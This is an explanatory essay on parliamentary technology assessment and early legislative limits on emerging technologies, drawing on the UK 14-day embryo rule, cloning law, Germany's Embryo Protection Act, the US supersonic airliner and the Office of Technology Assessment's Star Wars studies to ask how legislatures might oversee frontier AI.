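# Can legislatures shape frontier AI before its capabilities exist?

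## What is parliamentary technology assessment, and what counts as acting early?

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely consequences and of the choices open to decision-makers. A parliamentary technology assessment office does this work for a legislature, either as part of it or under contract. Germany's office has reported on subjects as varied as nanotechnology, gene editing, autonomous weapons and daylight saving time. EPTA's *What is Technology Assessment?*, a short statement by the European network of these offices, describes technology assessment as a "scientific, interactive and communicative" process that aims to help form public as well as political opinion. "Interactive" can include having ordinary citizens do part of the assessing, as some European offices do.

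### From Washington to Europe

The US Congress created the first such office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in October 1972. Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, gives two motives for it. (Armin Grunwald heads the German office, so he knows the field from the inside and also has a stake in its good name.)

One motive was early warning. The environmental movement was growing, and people had begun to notice that technologies caused unintended harm. Congress wanted "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology in time to use them when it legislated (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020).

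The other motive was power. The president's departments employed thousands of scientists, while Congress had very few. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained in 1963 that members had to take a great deal on faith. That same year, Senator Edward Bartlett said that committees considering a research programme far too often relied for expert advice on the scientists who had thought it up and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. Bartlett introduced a bill for a congressional science office, but nothing of the kind became law for nine years. In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher was still telling the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

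These motives conflict because early warning requires long studies of subjects that aren't about to come to a vote, while a counterweight to the executive has to answer questions about current bills. The Congressional Research Service records that some of OTA's critics thought its reports were too slow for lawmaking. OTA produced about 750 publications before Congress ended its funding in 1995.

Europeans soon took up the idea but were slow to act on it. *Introduction* (Nielsen and Klüver, 2016), the opening chapter of a book that argues for more technology assessment in Europe, dates the first proposals for a European counterpart to 1973. The member states would not accept a single office for the whole European Community. National parliaments were only slightly more willing. The German Bundestag also began its debate in 1973 but did not pass the necessary resolution until 1989. From the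 early 1980s, offices opened in Denmark, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Germany, and the European Parliament started its own in 1987. Belgium, Finland, Greece, Italy, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland followed later.

In 1990 the offices formed the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, or EPTA. In March 2026, EPTA's *Full Members* listed 14 full members and 10 associates, and EPTA's home page gave the same total of 24 that May. (Grunwald counts 13 full members and 12 associates.) Full members must operate in Europe, serve a parliament and have their own budget and secretariat. Associates have no vote. They include bodies in Chile, Japan and South Korea. The United States, which invented the institution, is also represented by an associate, the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that took over some of OTA's work.

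### Three ways to build an office

EPTA's *Organisational rules* distinguish three institutional forms: a permanent committee of members of parliament, a separate unit that serves members, and an independent institute with a mandate to advise parliament. The forms differ mainly in how closely politicians are involved in the work.

France uses a parliamentary committee for technology assessment. In the early 1980s, during debates on nuclear, space and cable programmes, the French parliament concluded that it could not judge the government's decisions on science and technology. It voted unanimously to set up the Office Parlementaire d'Evaluation des Choix Scientifiques et Technologiques (OPECST), under a law of 8 July 1983. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, in which the offices describe themselves, gives OPECST's purpose as informing parliament of the consequences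 of scientific and technological options. Only deputies and senators may lead it, and they choose the topics. Members are presumably more likely to read a report they have worked on, but an outsider may wonder how far their politics shaped it.

The Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag (TAB), which opened in 1990, serves members of Germany's parliament, but they don't run it. The middle form in EPTA's scheme is a unit of the parliamentary administration. That describes Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) better than TAB, because the Bundestag contracts the work out. It invites research institutions to bid every five years, and an institute in Karlsruhe has won each time. About every 18 months, the committees and party groups send in 40 to 50 requests for studies. TAB can handle roughly a dozen, and the research committee has to agree on the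 final list by consensus. Grunwald explains that if a simple majority were enough, the government's own parties could keep the opposition's topics off the list, because in a parliamentary system they hold the majority on every committee. The consensus rule presumably lets the opposition block topics as well. TAB's reports set out options and leave the choice to the Bundestag.

The Dutch Rathenau Instituut is of the independent kind. It advises parliament, but the education ministry, part of the executive, founded it in 1986 by a decree that guarantees its autonomy. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences governs it. In an account it wrote for EPTA in 2017 or earlier, the institute reported about 50 staff and an annual budget of around five million euros. It addresses the press and the public as much as members of parliament, so it is only loosely tied to day-to-day politics.

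### The Collingridge dilemma

All of these offices have inherited the hope of early warning, but the Collingridge dilemma is a well-known reason to doubt that it can succeed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Steering a technology away from harm requires somebody to know that the harm is coming while the technology can still be changed, and this rarely happens. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to justify changing it. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow", as *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes Collingridge.

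Knowledge of a technology's effects comes late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects appear only as people build it into products, sell them in quantity and arrange their lives and businesses around them. Nobody could have predicted suburbs by examining a car in 1895. The same process makes the technology harder to control, since everyone who has arranged a business around it has a reason to resist changing it.

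A government can ease the dilemma by learning more about a technology sooner, the approach Congress chose in 1972. It can also keep change easy for longer by preferring decisions it can reverse if they turn out badly. Collingridge favoured the second approach because he had little faith in forecasts. Parliamentary offices can help with either, though their founders usually had early warning in mind.

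Acting early, or "upstream," means acting during research and early development, before a technology works or before it is widely used. These are different situations, since a technology may already work but be in the hands of only a few people. The difference matters a great deal for AI, though it hardly mattered for most of the technologies that parliamentary offices have studied.

### What a legislature can do, and how anyone would know

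A legislature does not design reactors or train AI models. It acts on technology through four levers.

Funding is the tool that lets a parliament act earliest, because it votes on research budgets years before the research yields anything. It can fund the research, refuse to, or attach conditions. This works only on research that depends on public money, such as the vast government programmes Bartlett complained about, which Congress could have defunded. Refusing an appropriation stops very little of the research that private companies pay for.

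Laws can forbid, permit or license activities and impose duties, and they can bind private companies as well as public bodies. A law has to define what it applies to, which is difficult when the technology does not exist yet. Oversight means questioning ministers and agencies, holding hearings and demanding documents, and it often needs no new statute. Agenda-setting is the least forceful of the three. A debate or an inquiry can turn an obscure subject into one on which parties and ministers need a position, and with a very young technology that may be all a legislature can do.

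An assessment matters to the extent that it changes how legislators use these levers. Its influence is direct when it can be traced to a vote, law, budget or formal request. For example, according to Grunwald, after TAB's study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the federal government in 2003 to promote research into whether nanomaterials endanger health. Indirect influence changes what legislators know, discuss or think without leading to a traceable decision.

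Grunwald writes that most TAB studies work indirectly, and he thinks this is especially true for new technologies at an early stage, when the parties have not yet formed positions. If he is right, the earlier an assessment comes, the less likely it is to leave evidence that anyone could check. The absence of a vote is therefore weak evidence that an early study failed. But an office can easily claim that it "changed the conversation", and the claim is hard to refute. It deserves weight when someone outside the office can point to what legislators did or said differently.

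The offices acknowledge that their impact is hard to trace. The entries on impact in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* repeatedly mention that legislation seldom or never names the studies behind it, and that an assessment is one of many inputs a legislator receives. The Austrian institute says that a direct link between a project and a political decision can sometimes be shown, but usually cannot.

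So the offices track downloads, press coverage, committee agendas, requests for new studies and praise from members instead. In a 2009 survey, more than 80 per cent of a sample of 50 British parliamentarians had used POST's short briefings more than once in the past year. This is good evidence that members read the briefings, but not that the briefings changed any votes. Members who never open them may also be less likely to answer a survey about them. The European Parliament's office surveyed the 15 members who then sat on its own panel and a sample of staff. Unsurprisingly, it found strong agreement that members need impartial scientific information.

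Better records would help only to a point. A citation proves that a member used a briefing, but not that it changed their vote, because two members who have already decided can quote the same briefing in support of opposite votes. Showing that advice changed a law would also mean comparing it with the law that would have passed without the advice, which nobody can observe. The best available substitute is a close history of a single decision: what legislators intended before the report reached them, what they did afterwards, and who else was pressing them to do it.

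### Frontier AI, and two kinds of "not yet"

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. General-purpose models differ from systems built for one job, such as reading X-rays. A capability is something a model can do, as shown by testing or use.

In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They also write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research there, so each generation of models helps to build the next. The companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell.

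Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, suggest that the Collingridge dilemma is perhaps nowhere more apparent than in AI, whose risks are hard to forecast until companies deploy it at scale. They also describe the pacing problem, in which laws take years to pass while the technology keeps changing. In mid-2024 they asked 29 experts, very few of them from industry, about European AI policy. The experts tended to think that the measures they most wanted, such as a larger role for citizens, were among the less likely to happen. They also broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on enforcement than on their technical detail or scope. The panel was small and answered before the current generation of models existed, but its pessimism was more about institutions than about the technology.

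A legislature that wants to act before a capability exists may face one of two situations. In the first, which is the purest case of Collingridge's early stage, no model anywhere has the capability. There is nothing to test, so legislators have to reason from trends and theory, and the developers are guessing too.

In the other, a model can already do it, but only inside the company that made it. To the public and to parliament the capability looks like a thing of the future. To some of the company's staff it may be last month's test result. Here the legislature's ignorance has a different cause and a different cure. Better forecasting would be a roundabout way to learn what somebody already knows, and the more useful lever is oversight: the power to ask, to inspect and to have outsiders run tests. (The line between the two situations can blur, since a model may be able to do something that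 nobody has yet thought to test.)

The second situation resembles the one Bartlett complained about. His committees relied for expert advice on the scientists who had conceived the programmes under review, and a committee that wants to know what an unreleased model can do initially relies on the company that trained it. However, Congress had to approve the budgets of the programmes Bartlett was concerned with, whereas a company doesn't need Congress to approve its budget for training a model.

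## Have legislatures ever set limits before a technology worked?

Legislatures have done this a few times. In 1990 the British and German parliaments restricted procedures on human embryos that weren't yet possible, and in 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an airliner before anyone had built it. Denmark's decisions on gene technology and Chile's protection of brain data may also count. Not all of the rules worked as legislators intended, and the most famous one held for its first 25 years partly because nobody was able to break it.

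### The 14-day limit

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins an egg and a sperm outside the body. When Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England in 1978, Britain had hardly any law on the subject. In July 1982 the government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee's terms of reference, printed in Hansard (1984), the official record of parliamentary debates, covered "recent and potential developments", so it was asked to look ahead. It reported on 18 July 1984.

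The Warnock committee proposed a licensing authority for embryo research and a rule that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will form. Until then an embryo can still split into identical twins, which gave the committee a biological reason to say that no single individual yet existed. The exact number was a practical choice. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock defending it on the ground that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

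Parliament took six more years, and for a time it seemed likely to choose something much stricter. In November 1984 the Commons received petitions from people who welcomed Warnock's view that the embryo's status belonged in legislation but opposed the research itself. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill from Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research, but it ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned hard for the research, and in April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to let it continue within the limit.

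The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* became law on 1 November 1990. It prohibited anyone from creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body without a licence, and no licence could cover an embryo in which the primitive streak had appeared. The Act treated the streak as having appeared after 14 days at the latest, so an inspector could check compliance by counting days.

In 1990 no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for anywhere near that long. In May 2016, 26 years after the Act and 32 after Warnock's report, teams in Cambridge and New York reported the first cultures to come near the limit, with embryos surviving for 12 to 13 days. Both teams ended their experiments in time to comply with the rule, although no American statute required the New York group to do so.

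Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, points out that the limit hardly restricted scientists when Parliament set it, and that they began asking for an extension once it looked as if they could go beyond it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (December 2026), she wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, or only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

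She is right that the first 26 years prove little, but the years since 2016 are better evidence. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, wrote in June 2026 that researchers now destroy embryos at the limit because the law requires it, no longer because their technique fails. So for about a decade the rule has stopped scientists from keeping embryos past the limit, though they could and wanted to.

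The 14-day limit on embryo research may not last much longer in its present form. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the 1990 Act created, has recommended extending it to 28 days. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended 30, which would let researchers study the closure of the neural tube, the structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Each project going past day 14 would have to justify its own time limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition. The Council had consulted widely, including at a citizens' summit of about 110 people.

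The limit was never meant to be permanent, though one can read the pressure to relax it as proof that early limits give way when they start to restrict research. Those who want to go further have had to make their case in public and must still win a vote in Parliament. Without the Act, a laboratory that reached day 15 could have carried on.

### A ban on one method of cloning

The same Act contained a clause against cloning, but its wording didn't cover the method used to create Dolly the sheep. A cell's nucleus holds nearly all of its genes, and the Act uses "gametes" to mean eggs and sperm.

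1. Section 3(3)(d) said that a licence could not authorise "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from another cell. Anyone breaking this clause would therefore need an embryo to start with.
2. The scientists who made Dolly started with an unfertilised egg. They removed its nucleus, used an electric pulse to fuse the egg with a cell from the udder of an adult sheep, and prompted the result to develop.
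3. An embryo existed only at the end of this procedure. At no point had anyone replaced the nucleus of an embryo, so section 3(3)(d) didn't apply.
4. Section 1 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Nothing had fertilised Dolly's egg. On a literal reading, the human equivalent would not count as an embryo at all, and nobody would need a licence to make one.
5. The 14-day count started on "the day when the gametes are mixed". In cloning, nobody mixes any.

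Pattinson and Kind (2017), in *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning*, point out another mismatch that the courts overlooked. The clause required a nucleus "taken from a cell", but Dolly's makers used a whole cell.

The announcement of Dolly's birth in February 1997 therefore left British ministers with the question of whether the Act covered cloned embryos. Their lawyers advised that a court would look to the Act's purpose, which was to regulate embryos however people made them. But Baroness Knight later told the House of Lords that a former attorney-general, a former chairman of the Bar and a member of the HFEA had all warned that the law did not cover cloned embryos (Hansard, 2001).

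The ProLife Alliance, which opposed all destructive research on embryos, took the government to court. It asked for a ruling that cloning was unregulated, hoping that an alarmed Parliament would then ban it completely. On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane agreed with the literal reading of the law. *Applying Laws Across Time* explains that this would have left people legally free to put a cloned human embryo into an animal or to use one to produce a human clone.

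The government introduced an emergency bill in the House of Lords 11 days later, and it became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. The *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". That wording covers every method except fertilisation, which Parliament accepted, and mentions neither cloning nor nuclei. Lord Hunt, the minister in charge, explained that such terms meant different things to different people while the science was moving so quickly.

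The bill was still rushed. Peers had one day for all its stages, and nobody had consulted the Lords committee that was about to report on the subject. Knight complained that the bill did nothing about implantation into animals or artificial wombs, and said that rushed legislation and good law do not go well together.

The courts closed most of the gap. Hansard (2002) records that the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed Crane on 18 January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, agreed on 13 March 2003 in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003). The judges held that the words about fertilisation specified when a fertilised egg began to count as an embryo, and were not meant to exclude embryos made in other ways. They also held that section 3(3)(d) did not forbid Dolly's method, which suited the government because it wanted to license research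 on cloned embryos. The clause aimed at cloning therefore did not cover the method that mattered, which was regulated only because judges extended the general licence requirement to it.

Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, thought that Parliament had been unaware in 1990 that anyone could make an embryo without fertilisation. Bruno Quintavalle, the ProLife Alliance's leader, called this "complete rubbish" in the Progress Educational Trust's *shoddy judgement from law lords*, and said that the replacement of nuclei appeared in Warnock's report and in the debates on the Act. Another article from the same publisher, *interpreting the house of lords decision on cloning*, describes the technique as "new and unforeseen". Quintavalle had lost the case and was not a neutral critic, but the scientific literature supports him on the main point. In 1986 Steen Willadsen had reported in *Nature*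 that he had cloned sheep by fusing cells from embryos with unfertilised eggs whose nuclei he had removed. Dolly was new because the donor cell came from an adult. The way around the clause had been in print for four years when Parliament passed it, so the drafters could have learned of it by reading the journals carefully, without having to predict new technology.

Parliament repaired the wording in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. It deleted section 3(3)(d), started the 14-day count when the process of creating the embryo begins, and allowed people to place only a "permitted embryo" in a woman. In essence that means one made from an egg from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes. A list of what is allowed ought to be safer than a list of what is forbidden, since anything unforeseen falls on the forbidden side. Yet this one has a hole too. The Act says that nobody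 may place in a woman "an embryo other than a permitted embryo". Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that resemble embryos, and most lawyers assume that they are not embryos in the Act's sense. If so, *Regulating embryo models in the UK* points out, the ban does not cover them. (No responsible clinician would try it, because it would be dangerous for the woman.)

### Germany's ban on a result

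Germany's Embryo Protection Act, dated 13 December 1990 and in force from 1 January 1991, defines the cloning offence by its result, whatever the method. Section 6 punishes anyone who artificially causes a human embryo to develop with the same genetic information as another embryo, a foetus or a person, living or dead. Section 5 forbids artificially changing the genetic information in human germline cells, which pass genes to the next generation. Both offences carry up to five years in prison.

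These provisions came long before the techniques they covered worked. Scientists first obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. A Chinese team published the first report of gene-edited human embryos in 2015, and in November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in China.

The Bundestag had prepared through a commission of inquiry, a temporary body in which members of parliament and outside experts vote on a common report. The commission on the opportunities and risks of gene technology started work in 1984 and reported in January 1987, recommending a criminal ban on altering the human germline. It was not the only influence. A working group under Ernst Benda, a former president of the constitutional court, had reported to the research and justice ministers in 1985, and the justice ministry had been drafting its own bill. Because the country remembered Nazi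 eugenics, politicians were easily persuaded that criminal law should cover human heredity.

The German clause was harder to get around than the British one because it named the result, but it still left room for argument. A small part of a cell's DNA lies outside the nucleus, in the mitochondria. A clone made by Dolly's method has mitochondria from the egg as well as from the copied cell, so a defence lawyer could argue that its genetic information is not quite "the same". The Act also defines an embryo by reference to a fertilised egg, which raises the same problem as the British law. In 1998 the federal government took the view that the Act covered Dolly's method, but some lawyers disagreed, and no German court has had to decide.

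Other drafters avoided at least one of these difficulties. A European protocol against human cloning, which Pattinson and Kind discuss, defines "genetically identical" as sharing the same nuclear gene set, so differences in mitochondrial DNA don't matter. Spain's 1988 assisted reproduction law already prohibited cloning by any "procedure capable of originating several identical human beings", as quoted in *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning laws around the world. Spain's legislature had therefore written a rule broad enough to cover the technique that produced Dolly nine years before her birth was announced.

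### The airliner that Congress stopped funding

In the American case, Congress withdrew funding rather than passing a ban. In the 1960s the US government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing a supersonic passenger aircraft, and chose Boeing to build two prototypes. On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and on 24 March the Senate did the same by 51 to 46. The House reversed its vote in May, but the Senate did not, and Boeing never completed a prototype.

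Congress's decision about whether the United States should build a supersonic airliner is a weaker example of acting before a technology worked, because Congress already knew that such an airliner could fly. Military aircraft had flown faster than sound since 1947, and the Soviet Tu-144 and the Anglo-French Concorde had made their first flights in December 1968 and March 1969.

Congress drew its advice on the supersonic airliner from various outside sources. A White House review panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended cancelling the aircraft in 1969. The White House kept the report secret, but Garwin testified against the aircraft in 1970. Economists disputed the sales forecasts, and campaigners organised around sonic booms. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, counts the dispute among the controversies that led to the idea for the Office of Technology Assessment.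 The office opened too late to advise on the airliner.

Some of the worst fears were about the ozone layer, where the science was still unsettled. In August 1971, five months after the votes, the chemist Harold Johnston published his influential calculation that exhaust from a supersonic fleet could seriously deplete ozone. Congress did not need to resolve this hardest scientific question, because cost and noise were enough to turn a narrow majority against the programme, and members could judge those from ordinary evidence.

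Cutting the funds worked because Boeing would not continue at its own expense. It had no effect on Britain and France, which put Concorde into service in 1976. They found almost no buyers, which suggests that the economists were at least partly right.

### What made the limits possible

| Limit | Date | When the capability arrived | Main advisers | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: 14 days for embryo research | November 1990 | 2016 (cultures of 12 to 13 days) | Warnock committee | Licences and criminal law |
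| UK: no replacing an embryo's nucleus | November 1990 | 1997 (Dolly announced, by another method) | Warnock committee | Licences and criminal law |
| Germany: no cloning or germline changes | December 1990 | 2013 (stem cells from cloned human embryos), 2015 (edited embryos) | Bundestag commission, Benda group | Criminal law |
| US: no money for a supersonic airliner | March 1971 | 1968 and 1969 (foreign airliners flew) | Garwin's panel, economists, campaigners | Funding |

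In each case the state already had some control over something the technology needed. Congress paid for the airliner. Embryo researchers depended on donated embryos from clinics and worked in hospitals and universities, where an inspector could find them and a conviction would end a career. There were also few embryo researchers, and the American airliner programme had one main contractor.

It also helped that legislators could name the act they objected to. A court can establish whether an embryo is 15 days old. Parliament worded the cloning clause precisely but chose the wrong target, a laboratory procedure, when people were worried about the cloned child. Slow progress helped too, because it left time to notice and correct a bad definition, although Parliament did not use it. Britain had seven years between the Act and Dolly, and several more in which nobody was close to cloning a human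 being.

These four cases were chosen because a legislature acted, so they can't show how often early limits succeed, but they do suggest what to look for. Frontier AI has few leading developers, as embryo research did, but they work largely with private money, they generally need no licence to train a model, and their models improve within months. Frontier AI also has no obvious equivalent of the 14-day limit on embryo research, which is why some AI laws refer to the amount of computation used in training.

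None of these limits came from a standing parliamentary office. They owed far more to temporary commissions and to politicians who had to find a majority. This is partly because the American, British and German offices were brand new or not yet open when legislators made these decisions, so their absence doesn't show that they would have failed.

An advisory body's design also affects whether it will propose limits. Kunkle describes how American critics attacked technology assessment as "technology arrestment", and how Emilio Daddario, the congressman behind the idea, insisted that he did not intend it as regulation. In 1972 the bill's manager promised the House that the new Office of Technology Assessment would have no policymaking powers. An office founded on such promises can lay out the options for a limit, but it will hesitate to demand one. Warnock's committee could propose a numerical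 limit because it had instructions to make recommendations on a single subject and a government waiting for its answer.

### The cost of forbidding things early

The objection to setting limits this early is that a legislature that doesn't yet understand a technology will forbid useful things along with harmful ones, and nobody will see the loss because the research never happens. This objection has some force even against the 14-day limit. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that campaigns for a longer limit, says the rule discourages researchers even from projects that only come close to day 14. Scientists know little about the weeks after that day, when some miscarriages and congenital disorders begin.

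Germany's law hindered research more. Its Act forbids any use of an embryo that does not serve the embryo's own preservation, so German scientists could not derive embryonic stem cells. In 2002 the Bundestag let them import cells that foreign laboratories had already produced, which gave them some of the benefit of work that would have been a crime in Germany. Broad laws can also hinder research through the way they are interpreted. According to the Nuffield Council, Australian law has been read to treat stem-cell models as embryos, and this has effectively halted research on them there.

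In Britain, though, the realistic alternative to a limit was a complete ban rather than unrestricted research. The Commons had voted for Powell's ban in 1985 by more than three to one. The limit and the licensing authority gave hesitant members something they could support, and protected the research as it continued. The framework does not seem to have been merely hostile to science, since Parliament later widened the permitted purposes of research, and in 2015 Britain became the first country to legislate for mitochondrial replacement, a treatment that uses donated mitochondria to stop a mother passing on certain diseases.

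Smajdor also gives a reason to discount some of the supposed losses. Scientists' early promises that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases look exaggerated to her decades later. The people who predict the benefits of lifting a limit are often the ones who would do the research. Their predictions may still be right, but a legislature should want someone else to check them.

The objection is therefore strongest against broad criminal bans with no way to grant exceptions. A narrow limit run by a regulator does less harm, if legislators revisit it when the facts change. In Britain, Parliament has still not decided whether to move the limit, ten years after the first cultures came within a day or two of it.

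## What did the US Office of Technology Assessment change, and why was it closed?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) opened too late to advise the US Congress on the supersonic airliner, but it served Congress for more than twenty years. Several of its studies informed decisions about technologies already in use. Congress seldom asked it about technologies that had not yet been built. The main exception was President Reagan's missile defence programme, and OTA's work on it gave the office a bad reputation among Republicans that it never quite lost.

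### How a study ran

Under the 1972 Act, a congressional committee chair, OTA's governing board, or the director, after consulting the board, could request a full study. Most requests came from committee chairs. *Science and Congress*, Adam Keiper's history in The New Atlantis, written a decade after OTA closed, adds that the office wanted the consent of the committee's senior minority member, so that neither party could easily use OTA against the other. Ordinary members could ask for a briefing or a short paper, but not a full study.

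OTA's staff encouraged legislators to request studies. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a paper critical of OTA written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes a Senate aide who said that the staff were continually "lobbying" legislators to ask for them. This prompting was necessary because a committee can hardly request a study of a technology it has never heard of.

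OTA's board consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. It had to approve every full study at the start and every finished report. Warner found that the board usually approved new studies by acclamation, in meetings that averaged less than an hour. OTA's staff had already settled any disagreements with the board members' aides.

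A small team then ran the project, typically a director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups met about three times to criticise the work. Outside contractors supplied much of the analysis, and in the early years they wrote whole reports. Congressional staff could not easily absorb these reports, so OTA's own staff took over the writing, according to Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, in the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders reviewed a draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, but it had to send OTA's director and board a memo listing the main criticisms and its answers.

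OTA's finished reports set out options and their likely consequences, and left the choice to Congress. Blair says that OTA made recommendations only in its first assessment and came to see them as a mistake. Some members would have preferred more recommendations, and one leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that he needed "clear strategic advice".

OTA was small. From 1985 Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, though it also used temporary staff and contractors, and in the 1995 fiscal year Congress gave it $21.3 million. A typical study took 18 to 24 months. Warner and Keiper both put the cost of a typical study at about $500,000, but that seems to leave out most of the overheads. Dividing the 1995 budget by the 15 to 30 reports that OTA finished in a typical year gives $0.7 to $1.4 million per report. Only a few hundred of its roughly 750 publications were book-length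 assessments.

OTA also had unusual access to information. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 1972 Act required executive agencies to hand over data on request and allowed the board to issue subpoenas. The board apparently never issued one. According to Blair, when an agency was reluctant, a board member who also chaired a powerful committee could usually persuade it. The Act forbade OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so any test results it studied had to come from others.

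### Assessing a shield that nobody had built

On 23 March 1983 Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon became known as "Star Wars" because much of the attention went to lasers and other beam weapons in space. None of these weapons existed in the form the plan required. OTA expected Congress to ask about them, and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former OTA employee who decades later became secretary of defense. He had a higher security clearance than almost anyone on Congress's own staff.

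In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) admitted that most of the technologies were "only paper concepts" and that detailed engineering analysis was impossible. He reasoned instead from things unlikely to change, such as the physics of beams and rockets, and from how the Soviet Union could respond.

The new part of the plan was to hit missiles in their first few minutes of flight, while their engines were still burning. After that, each missile could release ten warheads and many decoys. The largest Soviet missiles burned for about five minutes, and the newest American one for three. But studies for the Defense Department had shown that engineers could build a missile that finished burning in under a minute, at a height of 80 to 90 kilometres, if they cut its payload by 25 per cent. A defender would have far less time to shoot, and some beams could not reach that far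 down into the atmosphere. The Soviet Union could build such missiles with existing technology, while the United States still had to invent the weapons to shoot them down.

Carter also showed why protecting cities costs much more than protecting missile silos. Suppose ground-based interceptors never miss but can defend only the place where they stand.

1. An attacker fires ten warheads at ten silos, and the defender wants one silo to survive. It chooses one at the last moment and stops the single warhead heading there. It needs one interceptor.
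2. The targets are now ten cities, and the defender wants to save them all. The attacker can send all ten warheads to any one city, so every city needs ten interceptors, which makes 100.
3. The attacker doubles its force to 20 warheads. The silo defender buys one more interceptor, and the city defender buys another 100.

Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis" for public hopes or national policy. He was more careful about a partial defence, whose value depended on strategic aims that experts disputed. He added that the government had not said clearly which kind it wanted, so there was no technical standard for judging the programme.

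The paper appeared in April 1984, just before a Senate hearing. On 4 June the deputy secretary of defense, William Taft, asked OTA to withdraw it. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the criticisms to the physicist Charles Townes, the former defense official William Perry and a retired general, Glenn Kent, for outside review. They advised him not to withdraw the paper, and he refused the request. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), which draws on OTA's archive, treats the refusal as the test of the office's independence.

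Warner objects that all three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence. He could have added that Carter's paper thanks Kent for helping with the research. His complaints about procedure are even stronger. The paper cost $29,700, which was $300 below the limit above which the director needed the board's approval. It had no advisory panel, and the board never approved it. Yet Gibbons read long passages from it to the Senate, and politicians and journalists understandably mistook one contractor's analysis for OTA's verdict. Even OTA's advisory council told Gibbons not to let this happen again.

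### What Congress did with the answer

OTA followed with a full assessment in 1985, which was more balanced but still gave supporters of missile defence little hope. Later that year Congress ordered a third study by law and specifically asked whether anyone could write the software. This time the 18-member advisory panel included executives from the defence contractors Hughes and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories, and Richard Garwin, who had advised against the supersonic airliner. The programme's chief scientist attended as an observer.

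By then the government had a more specific plan to start with rockets and add beam weapons later. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found that the first stage might be ready between 1995 and 2000 if research and production went extraordinarily fast. It might then destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads. It would take several more years to find out whether the beam weapons were feasible. The satellites would be vulnerable to nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union could probably adapt from existing missiles. OTA also noticed that the programme had never seriously studied what would happen if both countries had such defences in space, in which case each might gain by striking the other's defences first.

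OTA worried about the "Star Wars" software because nobody could test it realistically without a nuclear attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system would "likely" fail catastrophically the first time it was used. OTA had been more cautious, writing that there was a "significant probability" of such a failure.

Congress received the classified version at the end of August 1987, but the public had to wait until May 1988 while OTA and the Defense Department argued over what to release. The department still blocked the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system. OTA protested in its preface that the chapters told adversaries nothing they didn't know and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate".

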